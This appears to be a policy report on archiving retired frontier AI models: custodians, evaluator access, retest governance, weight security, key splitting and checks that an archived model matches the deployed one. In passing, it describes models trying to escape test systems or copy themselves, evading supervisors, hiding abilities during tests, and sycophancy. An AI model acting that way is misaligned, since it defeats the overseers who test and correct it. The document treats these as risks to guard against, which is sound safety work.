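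Libraries and archives have the best record of keeping things for a long time. *Preserving AI* (Wiegert, 2025) summarizes an article by Thomas Padilla, who warns that AI systems could be lost to history because they change constantly and run in closed environments. Archivists would be good at keeping the manifest, recording who had handled each file, and moving the files to new disks. But few libraries could protect a dangerous model from theft. In 2023 a criminal gang broke into the British Library's network and stole about 600 GB of data, which is more than a trillion-weight model takes up when compressed to 4 bits per weight.

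| Custodian | Independence from the developer | Security | Ability to run the model | Likely survival | Willingness to allow tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | None | Can be high, but many staff need access | Best | As long as the company | Low if results could embarrass it |
| Government AI institute | High, but open to political pressure | Depends on the site | Good, with the developer's help | Depends on later governments | High for safety tests |
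| National laboratory | High, but open to political pressure | Best | Good, if its chips suit the model | Decades | Low for foreign or university testers |
| Escrow company | Depends on who pays | Good for disks | Poor | As long as someone pays | Set by the contract |
| New foundation | High | Has to be built up | Has to buy or rent chips | Depends on its endowment | High |
| Library or archive | High | Usually too weak | Poor | Best | High, within copyright law |

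Volunteers have started archives of their own. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) describes a private file-sharing network whose members keep copies of openly released models. A member who shares the last remaining copy of a model earns four times the usual credits. The network checks files against the originals and publishes a signed catalogue so that others could rebuild the collection if LibreAGI disappeared. This is a good way to keep open models such as Llama or Kimi, but volunteers can't copy closed weights, and it would be unsafe to keep a dangerous closed model on hundreds of home computers.

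No candidate is good at everything, so it makes sense to divide the work. The developer could keep a copy that runs, and an escrow company or national laboratory could keep an encrypted one for use if the developer closed, lost its copy or refused a legitimate test. A library could keep the documents that aren't secret.

Governments could begin with a much cheaper step, a confidential register of frontier models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each government keep one, with facts such as the models' size, training data, test results and security. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, and those that didn't comply would be fined a share of their turnover. The proposal doesn't require anyone to hand over weights, but a government could add a few questions about whether the weights still exist, who holds them and when someone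 last ran them.

### Testing at the developer's premises

A developer could also keep every copy itself and let outsiders come in to test. This avoids creating another target for thieves and puts testers near the engineers who know the old software. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both started bringing in outside evaluators, mostly to examine new models and how they are trained.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes but can require it to redact some sensitive information.

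Those redactions were extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looks at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

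The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic in November to ask about the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied that the company couldn't give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The commercial reason for redacting should weaken as a model ages, because competitors have less to learn from a five-year-old design. An agreement on retests could therefore end the developer's right to redact trade secrets after a fixed number of years.

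*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The objection about authority matters more for an archive, because a developer that can end the arrangement at any time can do so just before a retest that worries it.

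OpenAI's evaluators have narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists four: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes what each will get in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo gets selected public and unreleased models, along with snapshots from training. METR gets snapshots and records from OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

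Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on any further access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, but it will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused.

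None of these terms mentions retired models. Transluce could ask for an old snapshot of GPT-4o, but OpenAI would decide whether to provide it. METR's access at Anthropic might include stored models in practice, but Anthropic doesn't seem to have publicly promised this. Transluce's restriction on internal-only models would be a problem for an archive, which should hold internal versions that did real work with significant permissions.

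Testers of an old model also need to talk to people who remember how it was made. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a six-person team that will work for four months and has the right to explain publicly what limited its work. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. For a model from 2026, the only person who remembers why a setting was changed may well be an engineer who wasn't on the list.

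Anthropic and OpenAI could add retired models to these arrangements fairly easily. Each year the evaluators could pick two or three from a complete list and give the company a month to get them running. This would also test whether the archive works, since the company wouldn't know in advance which models it would have to restore. The company could still close or delete the models, so someone else should hold a sealed copy.

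### Who could order a retest and publish the result?

Developers currently decide almost all requests for access to their models. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model that still exists, and a court can order access for a lawsuit, but a researcher who has a better test needs the developer's permission.

An archive's founding rules could give decisions about testing to a small panel of people with no financial stake in any developer. Anthropic already sets a similar standard for its evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. A regulator, an AI institute or a group of researchers could apply to the panel to test a model. The panel would consider whether the saved results could answer the question without running the model, and whether the testers could work securely. The developer could point out dangers or suggest a safer way to run the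 test, but couldn't block it. A 60-day limit on the panel's decision would prevent stalling.

The panel should also choose some models at random. If it approved tests only for models that already looked suspicious, the results would exaggerate how often release-day tests miss something. Ten random models a year would give regulators a fairer estimate, and the developers of those models could not complain that the panel had singled them out.

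The testers should publish their conclusions even if they find nothing. Some details, such as working instructions for making a pathogen, should stay secret permanently, but others should be withheld only temporarily. If testers found that a retired model could get around its supervisors in a new way, its successors might be able to do the same, and developers would need perhaps 90 days to check and fix them. If the developer and the testers disagreed about a redaction, the panel would decide.

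### How secure is secure enough?

The usual scale for rating how well weights are protected comes from a report by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, which interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, its summary of the report, the security company Irregular counts 38 distinct ways to attack weights. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the report. RAND estimated how feasible each attack would be for five kinds of attacker and defined a security level to match each kind. The budgets below are upper limits for a single operation.

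| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A skilled professional making an opportunistic attempt | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | $1 billion |

Some models in an archive need less security than others. RAND notes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so an archive could keep Llama on an ordinary server. A closed model that is weaker than the best downloadable one needs little more security, unless it still contains its developer's trade secrets. A model like Mythos 5 should have at least SL4 for as long as it can do things that public models can't.

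Few places are likely to offer that yet. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects this to become less common. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has been building prototypes to turn the top level into a standard AI companies could adopt.

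RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adds a separate scale for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and leaves the levels for weights unchanged. It identifies 44 ways to steal these secrets. Unlike a trillion weights, an idea can be memorized, so some of them could leak in a short conversation or a glance at a screen. An archive would need both scales because it would hold the weights and also the source code of kernels and compilers, which contains many of these ideas.

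### Why an offline copy is easier to guard

A model in service has to be online so that customers can use it. Its weights sit in the memory of many chips, often in several data centres, and engineers keep changing the software around them. RAND notes that the need for constant availability limits how far a company can isolate a commercial model.

Nobody needs immediate access to an archived model, so the custodian can encrypt the weights, keep the disks in a vault with no network connection, and require two people to be present whenever the vault is opened. A remote attacker then can't reach the weights online, and has to send someone or recruit an employee.

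Offline storage creates a problem because a disk that holds 2 TB fits in a pocket. RAND counts the size of frontier models as a help to defenders, since moving terabytes over a network is slow and easy to notice, but this doesn't help when someone carries out a disk. Guards at the door therefore have to catch the thefts that network monitoring would catch for a live model, and the encryption has to protect the archived model if they miss a disk.

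Much of this protection disappears during a retest. The custodian has to decrypt the weights and load them onto chips, and the testers bring in their own software, which could contain hidden code that steals the model. The model itself could also be a threat. Mythos 5 targeted real people outside its exercise in 2026, so testers should assume that a stored model with similar skills might try to break out of the test system or copy itself.

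The best defence is to run the test where the model is stored, on an isolated set of machines, and let only a small amount of text out. METR's standard test involves about 1,000 runs per model, which would produce 1 GB of transcripts if each took up 1 MB. A trillion weights compressed to 4 bits each take up 500 GB. If the custodian let out 1 GB a day, a thief who hid pieces of the weights in the transcripts would need 500 days to get them all, and could get at most 1.4% of them during a one-week test. After the test, the staff would erase the machines and destroy any disks that had held the decrypted weights.

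The remaining risk adds up over many tests. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of theft each time a model is started up for retesting (an invented number, since nobody knows the real one). An archive that tested 20 models every year for ten years would start up a model 200 times and have an 18% chance of at least one theft. If it collected requests and started each model only once every five years, there would be 40 startups and the chance would fall to about 4%. Most research could wait that long, but urgent investigations couldn't.

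### A key split among five holders

The encryption is only as safe as the key. If one person holds it, a thief has to bribe or threaten only that person, and if that person dies or loses it, nobody can read the file again. Secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, deals with both problems. It splits the key into pieces so that, for example, any three of five holders can rebuild it but any two together learn nothing about it.

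The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola. Suppose the key is 42. The archive picks two more numbers at random, say 5 and 2, and uses them to write

f(x) = 42 + 5x + 2x².

It gives the first holder f(1), the second f(2) and so on, then erases the formula.

| Holder | Share |
|---|---|
| 1. Developer | 49 |
| 2. Government AI institute | 60 |
| 3. National laboratory | 75 |
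| 4. Foundation | 94 |
| 5. Library | 117 |

The key is f(0). If the first three holders meet, they have 49, 60 and 75. The gaps between these numbers are 11 and 15, so the gap grows by 4 at each step. One step earlier it must have been 7, and 49 − 7 = 42. Other groups of three need slightly longer sums. The developer, the laboratory and the library, for example, would calculate

(15 × 49 − 10 × 75 + 3 × 117) / 8 = 336 / 8 = 42.

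Two holders can't recover the key, because countless parabolas pass through any two points and each gives a different key. Real systems use a key of about 77 digits and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number, so every possible key is equally likely to someone with two shares.

The arrangement prevents any one or two holders from opening the archive on their own, but the archive can still be opened if two shares are lost. If each holder had an independent 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing three or more would be about 0.1%. No single holder, including the developer, can stop three others from opening the archive.

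The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that the holders are independent. If all five kept their shares in the same brand of device, one flaw could expose every share. If three of them were in the same country, its government could order them to open the file. So besides being of different kinds, the holders should be in different countries and use different equipment.

Splitting the key also doesn't protect other copies of the weights, so a thief might go after the developer's own copy instead. Once three holders have unlocked the file for a test, the weights are as exposed as any other weights on a running machine. The holders should combine their shares only inside that machine, so that nobody sees the whole key, and the archive should encrypt the file with a new key afterwards. Splitting the key can't prevent someone from destroying the encrypted file or prove that the file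 contains the right model, which takes separate checks with hashes and proofs of storage. A thief who copies the encrypted file can keep it for decades in the hope that someone finds a way to break the encryption.

### Should some models be destroyed?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks some models would be too dangerous to keep under any protection. In *On model weight preservation*, a response to Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights, he accepts that there is a considerable case for preservation. But he thinks a model could plausibly be in use for some time before someone discovers that it is extremely dangerous, for instance because it can design biological weapons or improve itself. His reasons are that people kept finding new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release and that a capable model might hide its abilities during tests.

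Anthropic would then have to shut the model down quickly. If it kept the weights, outsiders might steal them, or the model or a related one might smuggle them out. Häggström concludes that keeping the weights could be unacceptably reckless, that Anthropic shouldn't honour its promise in such a case, and that it shouldn't have made the promise if such a case is plausible enough.

A rough calculation supports him for the most extreme models. Suppose a vault has a 1% chance of losing a model to thieves over ten years, and a theft would cause 100,000 deaths on average. Storing the model for those ten years would then cause 1,000 deaths in expectation, which hardly any research project could justify.

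But the model he wants to destroy is also the one investigators most need. They would have to find out why the first tests missed the danger, whether other models have the same ability, and whether anyone has already used it. AISI's investigation of Mythos 5, for example, needed new runs of the model as well as the saved record. If a similar investigation led developers to find the same danger in three models still in service, it could save more lives than deletion would.

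Deleting a model may also reduce risk less than it seems to. The developer still has the data and methods to train a similar model, and competitors may be only months behind. Once anyone can download an equally dangerous model, or if thieves already have a copy, deletion destroys evidence while reducing risk almost not at all. A developer facing lawsuits might also cite safety as an excuse to destroy evidence.

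A reader's comment under Häggström's post suggests a compromise. The developer would move the dangerous model to an offline, high-security site, let safety researchers study it there for a limited time, and then delete it permanently. That seems better than either rule on its own, if the site is ready beforehand. Otherwise, the developer would have to keep the weights of a model it knows is dangerous in ordinary storage while it builds the site.

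The conditions for deleting a model should be strict but possible to meet. Outside testers should first confirm that the danger is real and goes well beyond what people can already do with downloadable models. The panel should also find that no available site can protect the model well enough. Before deletion, investigators should have a fixed period, perhaps a year, to study the model, and courts with a pending case should have a chance to object. If the danger is severe enough and the storage weak, the panel could shorten the study period to days.

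Before the deletion, the archive should save whatever is safe to keep, including the test results and transcripts with the dangerous details removed, the training records, the classifiers and the rest of the product. Later researchers could then at least check how the panel reached its decision.

The split key offers a simple way to destroy the archive. If three of the five holders destroy their shares in front of witnesses, the remaining two can't rebuild the key, and every copy encrypted with it becomes unreadable, including any that a thief has taken. The developer would still have to erase its own working copies and those at its cloud partners, and outsiders would have to take its word that none was left.

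## How could an outsider check that the archived model is the one that was deployed?

Outsiders can check that a company still has a copy of a model, though they may have to take the company's word that it has deleted every copy. A tester who receives an old model in 2031 also needs evidence that nobody has changed it since it went into storage, and separate evidence that it is the model the public used.

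| Tool | Does the file still exist? | Is it unchanged? | Is it the model the public used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash published on release day | No evidence | Yes, once someone hashes the file again | Only if the company hashed the right file |
| Proof of retrievability, a random spot check of the stored file | Yes, on the day of the check | Yes, apart from damage small enough to repair | No evidence |
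| Auditor present when the company registers the file | Yes, on that day | No evidence about later changes | Yes, if the auditor also inspects the live service |
| Attestation, a chip's signed report on what it is running | No evidence | No evidence | Yes, for the servers that sent a report, if the hashes match |
| Comparison of the stored model's answers with recorded ones | Yes, because the model has to run | Large changes would probably show | Good evidence, but not proof |

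### Hashes, signatures and Merkle trees

On release day, a developer can publish a hash of the model's file, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. Testers who receive the archived file years later can hash it and compare the result with the published one. Changing a single weight out of a trillion gives a completely different hash. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the hash is 64 characters long and reveals nothing useful about the weights, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

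Comparing hashes works only for exact copies. An 8-bit version of a 16-bit model has a different hash even if it behaves almost identically, so the developer should publish a hash for every version it serves.

The developer should also sign each hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the hash came from the developer, and the developer can't later disown it. The signature doesn't prove its own date, since the developer could sign a new hash in 2030 and date it 2026. Recording the signed hash in a public log that accepts new entries but never changes old ones solves this problem.

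Developers could use an existing format. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool. It hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes, and it can record the signature in a public log. The tool is mainly meant to protect users of open models from tampered copies, but the developer of a closed model could publish the signed list and keep the files private. Signatures may become forgeable over several decades, so the archive should periodically sign its old records again with newer methods.

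Checking an ordinary hash requires reading the whole file. A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes that lets someone check one block of the file without the others. For a file with four blocks, A, B, C and D, the developer hashes each block, then hashes the results for A and B together, and does the same for C and D. It then hashes those two results together to get a single root hash, which it publishes.

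To check block C, an outsider needs only C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The outsider uses these to recalculate the root, which won't match the original if C has changed. A 2 TB file has about 500 million blocks of 4 KB, but checking one of them takes only 29 extra hashes, or less than 1 KB, because each new layer of the tree doubles the number of blocks it covers.

### Proving that the file still exists

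A developer could delete a model, keep its 64-character hash and give that to anyone who asked. *PORs* (Juels and Kaliski, 2007) starts with a simple way to prevent this. While the checker still has access to the model file, they choose a secret random key and calculate a hash from the key and the file together. Months later, they reveal the key and ask the developer for the same hash. The developer couldn't have calculated it in advance without the key, so a correct answer shows that it still has the file. Each key works only once, so monthly checks over five years would need 60 keys and 60 hashes.

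Juels and Kaliski reject this method because the holder has to read the whole file for every check. That matters for a company that stores millions of customers' files, but much less for a model archive. At 1 GB per second, reading 2 TB takes about 33 minutes, which is acceptable once a month. The method would also detect a change to a single bit.

One design, a proof of retrievability, needs only a small part of the file for each check. The checker encrypts the file and hides random blocks called sentinels in it. Because the file is encrypted, the holder can't tell which blocks are sentinels. For each check, the checker asks for the values at some of the sentinels' positions. If the holder has lost 20% of the file, each sentinel requested has about a one in five chance of exposing the loss, so requesting a few hundred will almost certainly expose it. The checker can use each sentinel only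 once and will eventually run out.

*Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) describes a method that avoids that limit. The checker uses a secret key to calculate a short tag for every block of the file, and the holder stores the tags with the file. For each check, the checker picks random blocks, and the holder combines those blocks and their tags into a proof. The proof is little more than 1,000 bits, however large the file is. The checker can verify it without having the blocks and can repeat the check as often as they like.

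If a fraction f of the blocks is missing and the checker picks c blocks at random, the chance of finding a gap is about

1 − (1 − f)^c.

If 1% of the blocks are missing, the chance that 460 random picks include at least one missing block is 1 − 0.99^460, or about 99%. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer version of the 2007 paper, gives this example for a file of 10,000 blocks. With 1% missing, 460 picks would work about as well for 500 million blocks, because the chance depends almost entirely on the fraction missing and the number of picks.

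Random sampling would usually miss a single missing block. Checking 460 blocks out of 10,000 has a 4.6% chance of including it, and with 500 million blocks the chance is about one in a million. Losing one 4 KB block of weights might barely affect a model, but archived weights should be encrypted, and Ateniese and colleagues point out that changing one bit can ruin an encrypted file.

Error-correcting codes protect against small losses by adding extra data that the holder can use to rebuild missing blocks. In the simplest case, an archive that has to keep the numbers 4 and 9 also stores their sum, 13. If the 9 is lost, the archive can recover it by subtracting 4 from 13. Real codes can repair many losses at once, so only extensive damage is permanent, and random checks are good at finding extensive damage. In Juels and Kaliski's design, the code and the sentinels make a file about 15% larger,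 which would add 0.3 TB to a 2 TB model.

The 2026 LessWrong proposal for retired models would use proofs of this kind, tied to a fingerprint that the company registers when it archives a model. Anyone could check the proofs, and the plan is safer than escrow because it doesn't require another copy of the weights.

The original methods assume that the file's owner prepares the file and someone less trusted stores it, but a developer that archives its own model does both. If the developer chose the secret key for the tags, it could make valid tags for invented blocks. An outsider therefore has to choose the key and supervise the preparation at the developer's premises. A Merkle tree has no secret key, so the developer could build one itself, but it would have to show the selected blocks at each check. With 460 blocks of 4 KB, that is less than 2 MB, and if the file is encrypted, the blocks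 reveal nothing useful. The choice of blocks should come from a public source of random numbers, so that the developer can't predict it.

Checking the encrypted file also doesn't require the holders of a split key to meet. But if the archive encrypts the weights with a new key after each retest, the new file has a different root hash, and someone independent has to confirm that the contents are the same.

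A holder can also pass every check and then refuse to hand over the file, as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge. Only a contract or a law can deal with such a refusal.

### Registering the right file

The LessWrong proposal acknowledges that a company could register a file full of zeros and preserve it for decades. A more likely problem is a mistake, such as an engineer archiving the last training snapshot without knowing that the public had used a slightly later one. A company worried about its reputation might also choose a version that refused dangerous requests more often than the one it had sold.

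Under the proposal, an outside auditor could check the weights using the same access that safety evaluators already get. The auditor should choose, at short notice, some of the servers that are answering customers and hash the weights loaded there, rather than just hash whatever is in a folder with the model's name on it.

Publishing the model's hash on release day makes cheating harder, because the company has to commit to one version before it knows which later tests the model will do badly on. It could still register a better-behaved version than the one it deploys, but it would have to plan the deception from the start and keep it up through every audit.

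Special hardware can do part of the auditor's checking. Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area that the server's owner can't secretly alter. The chip computes hashes of the software and weights loaded there and signs a report of them with a key built into the hardware. A user can compare the report with the published hashes before asking the model a question.

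In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this slows down a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100. With 64 requests at a time, the sealed-off model produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of less than 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. A frontier model split across tens of chips might lose more.

With attestation, outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer. It works only if the developer takes part and publishes the right hashes. Outsiders also need to be able to read the serving software. If they can't, they would know that a program with a certain hash was running, but not whether it passed some questions to a cheaper model.

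With the developer's help, an auditor can also compare the registered file directly with the live service. A model uses random numbers to choose tokens, and a number called the seed determines those random numbers. In the method from *DiFR* (2025), the service and a trusted copy of the model use the same seed, so they should produce almost the same text. This method distinguished a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It needed only two tokens when it used compressed records of the model's internal calculations.

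A cryptographic proof can show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that one such proof takes several minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. An auditor could wait that long for a few answers, but a frontier model may have a hundred times as many weights, and its proofs would probably take longer.

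### Comparing old answers with new ones

Outsiders can collect some evidence without the developer's permission. They can save a public model's answers while it is in service and compare them with the stored model's answers years later. The two sets won't be identical even if the weights are, so the comparison has to be statistical.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this kind of comparison. The tester takes about 25 prompts and collects around ten answers to each from both sources. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculates

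D = (average matches within the old answers) + (average matches within the new answers) − 2 × (average matches between old and new).

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and D is close to zero. Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 of 50 positions on average, but an old answer and a new one match at only 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets 1,000 times and recalculates D each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ.

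The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights and hidden watermarks in the text. It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions, though an archive could usually ignore that difference. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test on 31 commercial services that offered Llama models. The answers from 11 of the services differed from those of Meta's published weights.

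The test can also raise false alarms. When Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, tried it on services that were running the right model but with different system prompts, temperatures or added documents, it reported a different model in 29 of 30 trials. An archive that had lost the original system prompt could falsely accuse a developer of storing the wrong weights.

The opposite problem arises when a company splits traffic between two models, perhaps to save money or try out an update, so that the recordings contain answers from both. Cai and colleagues found that the same test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version.

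Fang and colleagues' own method tolerates changes in settings much better. It asks about numerical facts obscure enough that different models give different answers, but not so obscure that the original model's answer changes each time. The answers don't have to be correct. The method detected all 155 cases in which one model replaced another of similar or lower price, with no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. When only some requests went to the substitute, the method had a 95% chance of detecting the substitution once that share reached between 15% and 55%, depending on the pair of models.

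The weakness of this method for an archive is that a model's behaviour can change while its recall of facts stays the same. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have given nearly the same answers about obscure numbers as the version before it, so a test based on those numbers might not tell the two apart, even though a later tester would care about the difference in their behaviour.

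Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, take an approach that suits archives particularly well, because it needs only one recorded answer per prompt. The tester feeds each recorded answer through the stored weights and calculates how improbable each token was. Let sₜ be the surprise at token t, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. Let Hₜ be the average surprise to expect at that point and σₜ² its variance. The score for the whole answer is

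z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

If the stored model generated the answer, z should be close to zero. An answer from a different model tends to contain words that the stored model would rarely produce, which raises z. The tester may not know what temperature the public service used, so they first find the temperature that brings the scores as a group closest to zero. They then count the answers that still score above 3 and compare that count with the highest count that differences in settings alone would normally produce.

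In trials of Mei and colleagues' method with two open models, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of 26 honest services. When a substitute model produced 10% of 200 answers, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and type of request. Under the same conditions and with short answers, neither Gao and colleagues' test nor a newer one, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected the substitution at all. Mei and colleagues adapted both of those tests themselves, so the comparison may somewhat favor their own method.

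The method did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same Qwen model, running on its developer's own platform and writing long answers. In that case the method's power never exceeded 7%, even when the substitute wrote a quarter of the answers. It could have similar trouble with an archive that stored a neighbouring snapshot by mistake. That error should be easier to detect because it would affect every answer, but the trials didn't cover that case.

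Hidden reasoning is another obstacle. The probability of each word depends on everything the model wrote before it, including reasoning that many services don't show users. The auditor should therefore record some sessions with the reasoning included.

Two other methods can detect much smaller changes. One, published by Chauvin and colleagues in 2025, repeatedly sends a service the single letter "x" and tracks the probabilities of the first token in the reply. It can detect one step of further training. Over four months of monitoring 189 services, it found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them involving open models. But only 23% of the services that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned any probabilities.

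*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that needs only text. It looks for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely, so that the answer varies even at temperature 0. A tiny change in the weights usually breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt for 78% of the 131 services they tried. The method failed for two services that hid the model's reasoning.

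These methods would help little in checking a restored model in 2031, because new chips or software could break the ties as easily as new weights could. They are much better suited to monitoring the public service before the model is retired. If the developer has registered one set of weights and monitoring shows a sudden change in June, someone should ask whether there is a second set to register.

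Ordinary users could help with the check by asking simple questions. *Forty Questions* (2026) used one-word answers to requests such as "Name a fruit" and reports that they identified 92 of 96 services as the model they claimed to offer. For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records how often the model picks each one.

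*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which investigates unofficial resellers, warns that passing an equality test doesn't prove that a service runs the model it claims to, because the test covers only the samples that someone collected. If a company archived a version that refused more requests about pathogens than the deployed model did, questions about fruit wouldn't reveal the difference. The recordings should therefore include sensitive requests too, as far as the public service answers them.

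### From release day to a retest five years later

These tools work best together because each makes the others harder to cheat. Suppose a developer releases a model in March 2027 and retires it a year later, and testers want to examine it in March 2032.

| When | What happens | Who could cheat | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release day, March 2027 | The developer signs and publishes a hash of every file in the manifest | The developer, by hashing a different model | The auditor's inspection and the outsiders' recordings |
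| First weeks | An auditor hashes the weights on live servers and compares the service's answers with the registered file's | The developer, by preparing a few honest servers, or the auditor, by looking away | Recordings made through ordinary accounts, or a second auditor |
| Until retirement | Several outside groups record answers and publish hashes of their recordings | The developer, by giving known testers a different model, or a group, by inventing answers | Disagreement between the groups |
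| Every update | The developer registers the new weights | The developer, by updating the model quietly | Daily monitoring for small changes |
| Retirement, March 2028 | The auditor watches the archive encrypt the weights and publishes the encrypted file's root hash | The developer, by swapping the file first | A mismatch with the release-day hash after decryption |
| Every three months | The holder answers a random spot check | The holder, by deleting or neglecting the file | A failed or missing proof |
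| Retest, March 2032 | Testers decrypt and hash the file, restore the model and compare its answers with the recordings | Whoever runs the machines, by loading another model, or the testers, by using poor settings | A mismatch with reference outputs saved in 2027 |

The outside groups should keep their recordings secret until the retest, because a developer that knew the questions could train a substitute to give matching answers. If a group publishes a hash of each recording in 2027, it can show later that it didn't write the answers in 2032. If the API also signed every answer, no group could invent one. The recordings needn't cost much, since Fang and colleagues put one audit of GPT-6 Astra at about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

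A mismatch in 2032 could have an innocent cause. If the decrypted file has the wrong hash, it isn't the file the developer registered, and the testers should ask for another copy. If the hash is right but the model can't reproduce the reference outputs, the restoration is probably faulty, and the engineers should check the settings and kernels before anyone accuses the developer.

The most suspicious result would be a model that has the right hash and reproduces the reference outputs but doesn't match the public recordings. The testers should first check the routing records, because a fallback model may have produced some of the recorded answers. If that doesn't explain the mismatch, and the testers used the original system prompt, the developer probably registered a model that the public never used.
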